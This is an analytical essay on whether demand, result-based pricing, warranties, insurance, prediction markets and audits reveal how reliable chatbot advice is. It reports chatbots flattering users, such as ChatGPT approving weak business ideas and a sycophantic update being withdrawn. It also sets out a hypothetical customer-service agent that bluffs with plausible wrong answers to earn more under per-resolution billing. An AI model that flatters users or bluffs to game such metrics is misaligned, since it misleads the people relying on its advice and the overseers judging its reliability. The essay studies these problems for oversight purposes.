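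The study covered only transcripts, not what people did afterwards, so it doesn't show whether flattery was good for business. A useful follow-up would compare how often users returned after flattering and frank conversations on the same subject. The company would have to assign the two styles at random, because people who want agreement might both push for it and return more often, which would skew the comparison.

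### Users who notice flattery and stay

Users can test whether a chatbot is too agreeable. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum between July and December 2025. Some users tested ChatGPT by proposing ideas they knew were bad, or by putting the same question to a rival chatbot. One entrepreneur found that ChatGPT approved every weak business idea they suggested.

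Users who noticed the flattery responded in different ways:

- Some wrote standing instructions that told ChatGPT to challenge their reasoning, or worded their questions so that it couldn't guess what they wanted to hear.
- Some learned to skip the compliments. One said that their eyes now jumped to where the actual content started.
- Some switched to a competitor, such as xAI's Grok.
- Others stopped discussing personal matters with AI and used it only for practical tasks.

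Only switching would clearly show up in sales. People who skipped the compliments were still active users, even though they disliked part of the product. Those who had stopped asking for personal advice might have kept their subscriptions for coding. Users who had written their own instructions were paying for a less flattering chatbot than other people got.

We can't tell from the forum how common any of this is, because the researchers searched for posts about flattery and related subjects and so found people who cared about it. They classified about 9.5% of the discussion as negative about sycophancy and 10% as positive by looking for emotional words, so a complaint that quotes ChatGPT calling a question "beautiful" could easily count as positive.

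### Growth and subscriptions

ChatGPT kept growing after it began flattering users less. It had about 500 million weekly users in late April 2025, 700 million when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August, and 900 million by February 2026. So a large company can reduce flattery and still gain users. But growth slowed. Adding 200 million users took just over three months before GPT-5 and about six months after it. The change in tone might have slowed growth, or ChatGPT might have been running out of new people to reach while its competitors improved. The totals don't show which explanation is right, because nobody knows how fast ChatGPT would have grown with GPT-4o.

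Subscriptions should be better evidence than visits, since people pay for them. But the number of subscribers also depends on the terms offered. In November 2025, OpenAI began giving eligible users in India a free year of Go, which could add millions of subscriptions without any improvement in the advice.

Paying more doesn't always buy a better model. In October 2026, OpenAI's Go subscribers used the same model for ordinary chats, GPT-6 Luna, as people who paid nothing. They paid mainly for a larger allowance of messages, files and images. Plus subscribers got a different model, GPT-6 Sol, but their plan also had no adverts and included coding tools. In September, OpenAI had introduced a $500-a-month plan alongside its existing $100 and $200 plans. The new plan mainly offered a higher usage limit and a faster version of GPT-6 Astra, so someone who moved up from the $200 plan was paying for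 more answers, or quicker ones, from a model they could already use.

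## Whether overseers can use market signals as evidence of reliability

Sales, subscriptions and return visits depend partly on how accurate a chatbot is and partly on how much people like using it, but an overseer sees only the combined effect. A simple model shows how much an overseer can learn about accuracy from these figures.

### How much demand reveals

Suppose that across a group of chatbots

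demand = accuracy + appeal + noise

Appeal means anything users like that doesn't make the advice more accurate, such as flattery or a confident style. Noise includes advertising, price changes and luck. Suppose also that the three parts are uncorrelated and that each has a variance of 1 (variance is the average squared distance from the mean).

The share of the variation in accuracy that demand explains is their squared correlation:

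share explained = (covariance of accuracy and demand)² ÷ (variance of accuracy × variance of demand)

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. Because accuracy is uncorrelated with appeal and noise, its covariance with demand equals its own variance, which is 1. The variances of uncorrelated quantities add, so demand has a variance of 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Accuracy therefore explains 1² ÷ (1 × 3), or one third, of the variance in demand.

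If chatbots differ more in appeal, with a variance of 4 instead, the variance of demand is 1 + 4 + 1 = 6. The covariance of demand and accuracy is still 1, so demand explains only one sixth of the variation in accuracy.

Suppose that appeal again has a variance of 1, but more accurate chatbots tend to be less appealing, with a covariance of −0.5. The covariance of accuracy and demand falls to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The variance of demand is 3 + 2 × (−0.5) = 2, because the covariance between two parts of a sum counts twice in the sum's variance. The share explained is 0.5² ÷ (1 × 2), or one eighth.

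If all these quantities follow bell curves, we can convert the shares into the chance that the more popular of two chatbots is also the more accurate one:

| Appeal | Share explained | Chance that the more popular chatbot is more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Variance 1, uncorrelated with accuracy | 1/3 | 70% |
| Variance 4, uncorrelated with accuracy | 1/6 | 63% |
| Variance 1, covariance −0.5 | 1/8 | 62% |
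| Variance 4, covariance −1 | 0 | 50% |

The last row combines the two problems. Appeal has the same correlation with accuracy as in the third row, −0.5, but its larger variance makes the covariance −1. An overseer who ranked these chatbots by demand would do no better than chance. If appeal varied even more, the more popular of two chatbots would usually be the less accurate.

Nobody has measured these variances for real chatbots, so the numbers only illustrate how quickly the evidence can weaken.

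### What happens when developers train on demand

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical relationship tends to break down once a government tries to use it for control. People now apply this observation, known as Goodhart's law, to any measure that becomes a target. A developer that trains a model on what users choose, or launches whichever version wins an A/B test, rewards gains in appeal as much as gains in accuracy. Appeal is often easier to add. OpenAI's April 2025 update did well in an A/B test, but the company soon withdrew it as too sycophantic.

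Training models on user demand can make their appeal vary more, because some developers will do more of it than others. It can also create a negative correlation between appeal and accuracy, because a developer with a fixed budget has less to spend on accuracy if it spends more on appeal.

Competition can produce the same correlation even without that trade-off. Suppose half of new chatbots are accurate and half are appealing, and the two qualities are unrelated, so all four combinations are equally common. If competition eliminates the chatbots that have neither quality, every inaccurate chatbot that survives is appealing, but only half of the accurate ones are. The correlation between accuracy and appeal among the survivors is −0.5.

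Training on demand could eventually have the opposite effect. If users have a preferred level of validation, as Conlon and Schwardmann suggest, every developer might end up close to it, and chatbots would differ little in appeal. If they didn't differ in appeal at all, demand would explain half of the variation in accuracy. An overseer could rank the chatbots by accuracy better than before, but couldn't tell from the ranking whether they had all become less accurate.

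### Why a fall in demand is more useful than a rise

Demand still has some advantages over testing. It is easy to observe, and users bring problems that no tester thought of. Averaging over millions of people also removes much of the noise. In the first version of the model, removing all the noise would raise the share explained from one third to one half. Adding more users can't raise it further, because users tend to find the same things appealing.

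*Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes a decline in the performance of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on complex engineering tasks. The tool's creator, Boris Cherny, attributed the decline to two design changes, one that let the model decide how long to think and another that set its default effort to a middle level. Both changes saved computing and time. A test of simple tasks could easily have missed the harm, but programmers would notice it, so demand might reveal it.

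An overseer could use demand as an alarm, investigating when it falls, or as a certificate, approving a product when it rises. Suppose one update in ten makes a chatbot's advice noticeably less reliable. Demand falls after 60% of these bad updates and 10% of the others. It rises after 30% of the bad updates, because some of them add flattery, and 40% of the others. Out of 1,000 updates:

- demand falls after 60 bad updates and 90 others, so a fall raises the chance that an update was bad from 10% to 40%;
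- demand rises after 30 bad updates and 360 others, so a rise lowers the chance only from 10% to about 8%.

Overseers can use market signals as alarms even if the signals are wrong fairly often, because an investigation follows and a false alarm does not do much damage. Using them to certify products is riskier, because a mistaken certificate may end the investigation. If regulators approved products because they were popular, developers would also have one more reason to pursue popularity.

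But an overseer can't assume that an update is good just because there was no alarm. In the example, 40 of the 100 bad updates cause no fall in demand. Where users can't check the advice, demand might fall after 12% of bad updates and 10% of the others, so a fall would be almost no evidence that an update was bad. Some users also protested when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the more accurate GPT-5, so an improvement can set off an alarm too. Overseers would probably do best to track users who can check their answers, such as programmers, separately from everyone else.

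### Paying only for good results

Demand would be better evidence if users paid only when the advice turned out to be right. When buyers pay by the token, a seller can profit by secretly using a cheaper model. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024) show how a buyer can remove this incentive by paying according to the quality of the answers, in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*.

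Suppose a good model costs the seller 3 cents per answer and passes the buyer's check 90% of the time, while a cheap model costs 1 cent and passes 80% of the time. If the buyer pays t cents for each pass and nothing for a failure, the seller will use the good model when

0.9t − 3 ≥ 0.8t − 1

which requires t to be at least 20 cents. The necessary payment is the difference in cost divided by the difference in pass rates. It is high here because a pass is weak evidence about which model produced the answer. If the cheap model passed only half the time, 5 cents would be enough.

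Saig and colleagues prove that the contract with the smallest maximum payment works like a statistical test of which model the seller used. If R is the sum of the test's two error rates, the maximum payment is the difference in cost divided by 1 − R. In the example, the cheap model passes 80% of the time and the good one fails 10% of the time, so R is 0.9 and the maximum payment is 2 cents ÷ 0.1 = 20 cents.

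One study used existing benchmark scores to calculate payment contracts for Meta's old Llama 2 and Code Llama models. The buyer had to pay more on the easier of two programming benchmarks, because the models' pass rates were closer together there. Not knowing the seller's exact costs raised the expected payment by about 15%. Because the study only calculated contracts from existing scores, it doesn't show how a real company would respond to them.

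If the checker gets one verdict in ten wrong, the good model passes 82% of the time and the cheap one 74%, so the payment has to rise to 25 cents. If the checker is right half the time, both models pass equally often and no payment will work. A checker that passes confident mistakes more often than hesitant correct answers could also make the cheap model more profitable at any payment.

Customers who can leave at any time cause another difficulty. Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026), in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, consider a customer who pays for the first success and then stops, as someone might after getting a proof of a theorem. The seller gets one payment whichever model it uses, so it prefers the model with the lower expected cost per success. In the data they use, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 61% of the time and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50%, but Opus cost about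 3.4 times as much per attempt. Each success from Opus cost about 2.8 times as much on average, so a seller would choose Sonnet. Velasevic and colleagues propose tying the payment to the accumulated statistical evidence about which model has been answering. This works no matter when the customer stops, but the customer still has to score the answers.

Scoring advice can cost more than it is worth. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which, in effect, good advice is worth $2 to the buyer and costs the seller $1, but checking whether it is good costs another $1, so the buyer gains nothing. The paper's solution is to start with a cheap check and pay for a better one only when it is likely to help.

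Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe a test of this approach with three OpenAI models. The cheap check was the length of the answer. The best contract paid a small amount for long answers without inspecting them, and had a more advanced model inspect short ones. It left the buyer 14% better off than paying by length alone. But a real seller could pad its answers to avoid inspection. The test didn't account for this, because the seller could choose only which model to use.

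### How companies define a result

More AI companies are charging by result. In a 2026 survey by the investment firm ICONIQ, 23% of companies building AI products did so, up from 18% six months earlier (Rike and Buchanan, 2026, *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing*). OpenAI has begun to let some large customers pay only when its AI completes tasks such as answering support requests (The Information, *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*).

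What an overseer can learn from these payments depends on what counts as a result. Intercom charges businesses $0.99 each time its customer-service agent, Fin, resolves a conversation. It counts a conversation as resolved if the customer says the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help, so a frustrated customer who gives up can count as a success. Intercom doesn't charge when Fin passes a customer to a human because it can't answer, and it cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help.

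Suppose 100 customers contact a company on these terms. A careful AI agent answers 70 correctly and passes the other 30 to human staff, which earns $69.30. A bluffing agent gives those 30 customers plausible wrong answers instead. If ten of them come back, it earns $89.10. An overseer who judged the agents by their earnings would think the bluffing agent was better.

Zendesk charges only if the conversation stays closed for 72 hours and an AI evaluation confirms that the agent dealt with the problem, according to Tutova's *Zendesk CEO says AI is already doing up to 90% of its customer service* (2026). This should catch some bluffing, but a customer who is wrongly told that a guarantee has expired may never come back, so the conversation would stay closed. In *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate*, Zendesk's competitor Fin warns that most sellers use their own AI to grade their own work, which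 is a conflict of interest when the grade determines the bill. Fin nevertheless recommends its own AI-based quality score in the same article.

Larger results, such as higher sales, are harder to credit to the AI. 董 reports in *Salesforce为例，AI改变软件“定价模式”* that Salesforce now offers contracts in which customers pay according to the extra sales its AI brings in. The payments company Stripe warns that a rise in sales might come from marketing, a change in the product or the time of year. A fair contract would need an estimate of what the customer would have sold without the AI.

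### Refunds and warranties

A seller can also promise a refund if the advice is wrong. This promise costs more for sellers who are wrong more often, so a generous refund promise could be a sign of reliability.

Suppose adviser A is right 90% of the time and adviser B 60%. Each can sell an answer for $25 with a warranty that pays the buyer $50 if the answer is wrong. The warranty costs A $5 per answer on average and B $20, so A keeps $20 and B keeps $5. If B can earn $10 per answer by selling without a warranty, it won't offer one, and buyers can treat the warranty as evidence that an adviser is reliable.

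This assumes that buyers discover every mistake and claim for it. If they claim for only one mistake in five, the warranty costs B $4 per answer, and B will copy A. With these numbers, the warranty separates the two advisers only if buyers claim for more than three-quarters of the mistakes. A seller could make up for missing claims with a larger payout, but a $250 payout on a $25 answer would tempt buyers to report correct answers as wrong, so someone would have to judge the claims.

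董 reports that the programming company Cognition has made a promise of this kind, offering business customers up to $10 million in credit if it doesn't deliver engineering work worth at least what they paid. Programming suits a warranty because buyers can test the work. But a credit is weaker evidence than a cash refund, because it costs the seller less and is useful only to customers who stay. The company and its customers could also disagree about what the work was worth.

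### What insurers charge

An insurer that has to pay for an AI's mistakes has a strong reason to find out how often the AI makes them. If one company has a 1% chance each year of a $10 million loss and another has a 2% chance, insuring them costs an average of $100,000 and $200,000 a year, respectively. An overseer who saw that the second company paid twice the premium could conclude that it was riskier.

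But an insurer that can't tell the companies apart will charge both about $150,000. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) expect this to happen with AI because it happened with cyber insurance. Governments had hoped that insurers would identify the best security practices and charge less to companies that adopted them. Instead, insurers relied on questionnaires, which could show whether a company encrypted its data but not whether it did so properly. Most set their prices by revenue and industry, and a surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 took them by surprise.

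Claims are also too rare for insurers to learn much from them quickly. If an insurer covered 100 companies with a 1% yearly risk and 100 with a 2% risk, the safer group would have at least as many claims as the riskier one in about two years out of five. By the time the insurer had enough data, the companies would be using different models.

Many insurers may prefer to avoid the risk. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, whose standard forms most US general liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains that insurers have little loss history and that one faulty system can cause thousands of identical claims at once. According to a lawyer in Jergler (2026), *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, insurers were increasingly asking state regulators by July for permission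 to use the exclusions. It wasn't yet clear how many would adopt them.

These exclusions apply to generative AI in general, so they aren't evidence about any particular chatbot. They also concern physical injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. Bad advice about a quarrel or a missed tax deduction would rarely lead to such a claim.

Buying AI insurance isn't necessarily a sign that a company's AI is reliable either. A survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry research group, suggests that companies are more interested in AI cover if they have already had a serious AI incident.

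Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, is more hopeful about insurers as private regulators. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company that didn't fund the research, argues that insurers could do most to reduce harm from catastrophes outside the ordinary relationship between seller and customer, and that this would probably require a carefully designed legal mandate. Everyday bad advice belongs with the small risks and product failures, where Trout sees much less potential because market pressure already gives companies a reason to take care.

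Insurance premiums could still be informative for narrow uses. Schwarcz and Wolff note that, for years, a few insurers have sold guarantees that a particular AI system will perform as promised. An insurer can price such a guarantee if it can measure the system's errors on a well-defined task, but an overseer could then look at those measurements instead of the premium.

### Betting on accuracy

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a certain event happens. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a panel of doctors finds that a chatbot answered at least 95% of a secret set of medical questions safely. A price of $0.70 suggests that traders put the chance at about 70%. Someone who has noticed a flaw in the chatbot can profit by selling the contract. Being flattered by the chatbot doesn't help traders win the bet, so its appeal should affect the price much less than it affects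 subscriptions.

Similar markets have worked fairly well in science. In 2015, Anna Dreber and colleagues reported an experiment in which researchers bet on whether published psychology findings would hold up when other teams repeated the studies. The market prices predicted the right outcome about 71% of the time. These bets could be settled because the other teams did repeat the studies.

If a prediction market has no panel or repeat study to settle its bets, they must be settled some other way. Polymarket has run bets on which company would have the best AI model at the end of a month, and settled them with a leaderboard based on users' votes. Traders in such a market profit by predicting what users will like, so an overseer would again learn about popularity.

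Even a market that pays out according to a real test can be unreliable. Few people may want to trade contracts about one chatbot's tax advice, and a price based on a handful of bets is easy to distort. The developer's employees may know the result in advance. If the test questions leak, the developer can train on them, and traders will correctly predict a high score that doesn't reflect the advice users get.

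### Independent tests at the point of sale

A more direct approach is to have an independent tester measure a chatbot's accuracy and show buyers the result before they pay. If a chatbot is right 90% of the time, a test of 1,000 randomly chosen questions will usually measure its accuracy to within two percentage points. At $50 for an expert to check each answer, the test would cost $50,000, which is little for a product with millions of users. So when experts can establish the right answers, the low cost of demand data is a weak reason to rely on it.

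Judging by the bidding experiments, buyers would probably still underreact to the results, but the overseer could use them directly.

Whoever tests the reliability of AI advice has to be independent of the company selling it. Esther Duflo and colleagues studied the effect of auditor independence in a 2013 paper on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. Those auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. The researchers assigned other auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors reported more honestly, and the factories they audited polluted less.

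*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for independent audits of the leading AI developers that would give auditors secure access to information the companies don't publish. This access could reveal hidden instructions like those Greubel and colleagues gave their chatbot to promote a bad investment. However, the proposed audits cover companies' safety and security practices, so a company could pass one even if its chatbot gave inaccurate tax advice.

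Tests can also fail for the same reason that demand does, because developers will train for a published score once buyers rely on it. Testers would need to use new questions and repeat the test after updates. They would also need to include users who push for a wrong answer, as Naveed and Fain did.

### Asking for bids again after the truth comes out

An overseer could ask people to bid for a chatbot's advice, show them how often its earlier advice was right, and ask them to bid again. In the bidding model, the first bid is (q − ½) × S + h, where q is the accuracy users believe in, S is the stake and h is the pleasure of agreement. If users then learn the true accuracy p and enjoy the chatbot as much as before, the second bid is (p − ½) × S + h. Subtracting one from the other gives

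fall in the bid = (q − p) × S

If users bid for a chatbot's advice before and after learning its true accuracy, the pleasure of being agreed with raises both bids equally, so it doesn't affect the difference between them. Suppose a correct answer wins $100, and users would be right 50% of the time without advice. They think the chatbot is right 80% of the time, but it is right 60% of the time. If its manner is worth $5 to them, they will bid $35 before learning this and $15 after. The $20 drop shows that they overestimated its accuracy by 20 percentage points. The advice is worth $10, so the other $5 of the second bid is what they pay for its manner.

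Real bids probably wouldn't move this far, since feedback after every round barely lowered them in the second Osaka experiment. If people made only a third of the right adjustment, the overseer would see a fall of about $7 and conclude that users had overestimated the accuracy by 7 points instead of 20.

The overseer also has to know p before showing it to anyone, so the overseer learns nothing new about accuracy from the second bid. That bid is useful for finding out whether users are being misled, and whether they would still pay for the chatbot's company once they knew the truth. An overseer can learn about accuracy from this method only when users learn the truth from someone else. For example, people who used a chatbot for their tax returns could bid again after the tax office replies, though those bids would still not reflect any missed deductions.

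### How much checking is still necessary

None of these methods requires someone to check every answer. In the example of payment by result, a buyer could check one answer in a hundred at random and pay $20 for each checked answer that passes, instead of 20 cents for every pass. The seller would earn the same on average and have the same reason to use the good model. Saig, Garbuz and colleagues show that in theory a buyer could reduce the cost of checking almost to zero by checking less and less often and promising larger and larger payments for answers that pass. They regard this as unrealistic, because buyers can't promise unlimited payments and sellers may be unable to verify that the buyer checks as often as promised.

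Publishing the results of such checks could also help raise buyers' chance of learning the truth above about 38%, the level at which honesty became profitable in the earlier reputation example.

Market signals can be evidence of reliability only if some answers can be checked. If nobody ever learns which advice was right, an accurate adviser and an equally convincing inaccurate one will earn the same payments, owe the same refunds and face the same claims, and no bet on their accuracy can be settled. An overseer could test the advisers on similar questions with known answers, but would have to assume that they behave the same way on questions whose answers can't be checked.

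Overseers can still catch some errors without knowing the truth. They could describe the same quarrel to a chatbot twice, once from each partner's side, and ask who was mainly at fault. If it blames whichever partner isn't telling the story, at least one answer is wrong. A chatbot that blames the same person both times passes this test but could still be wrong.
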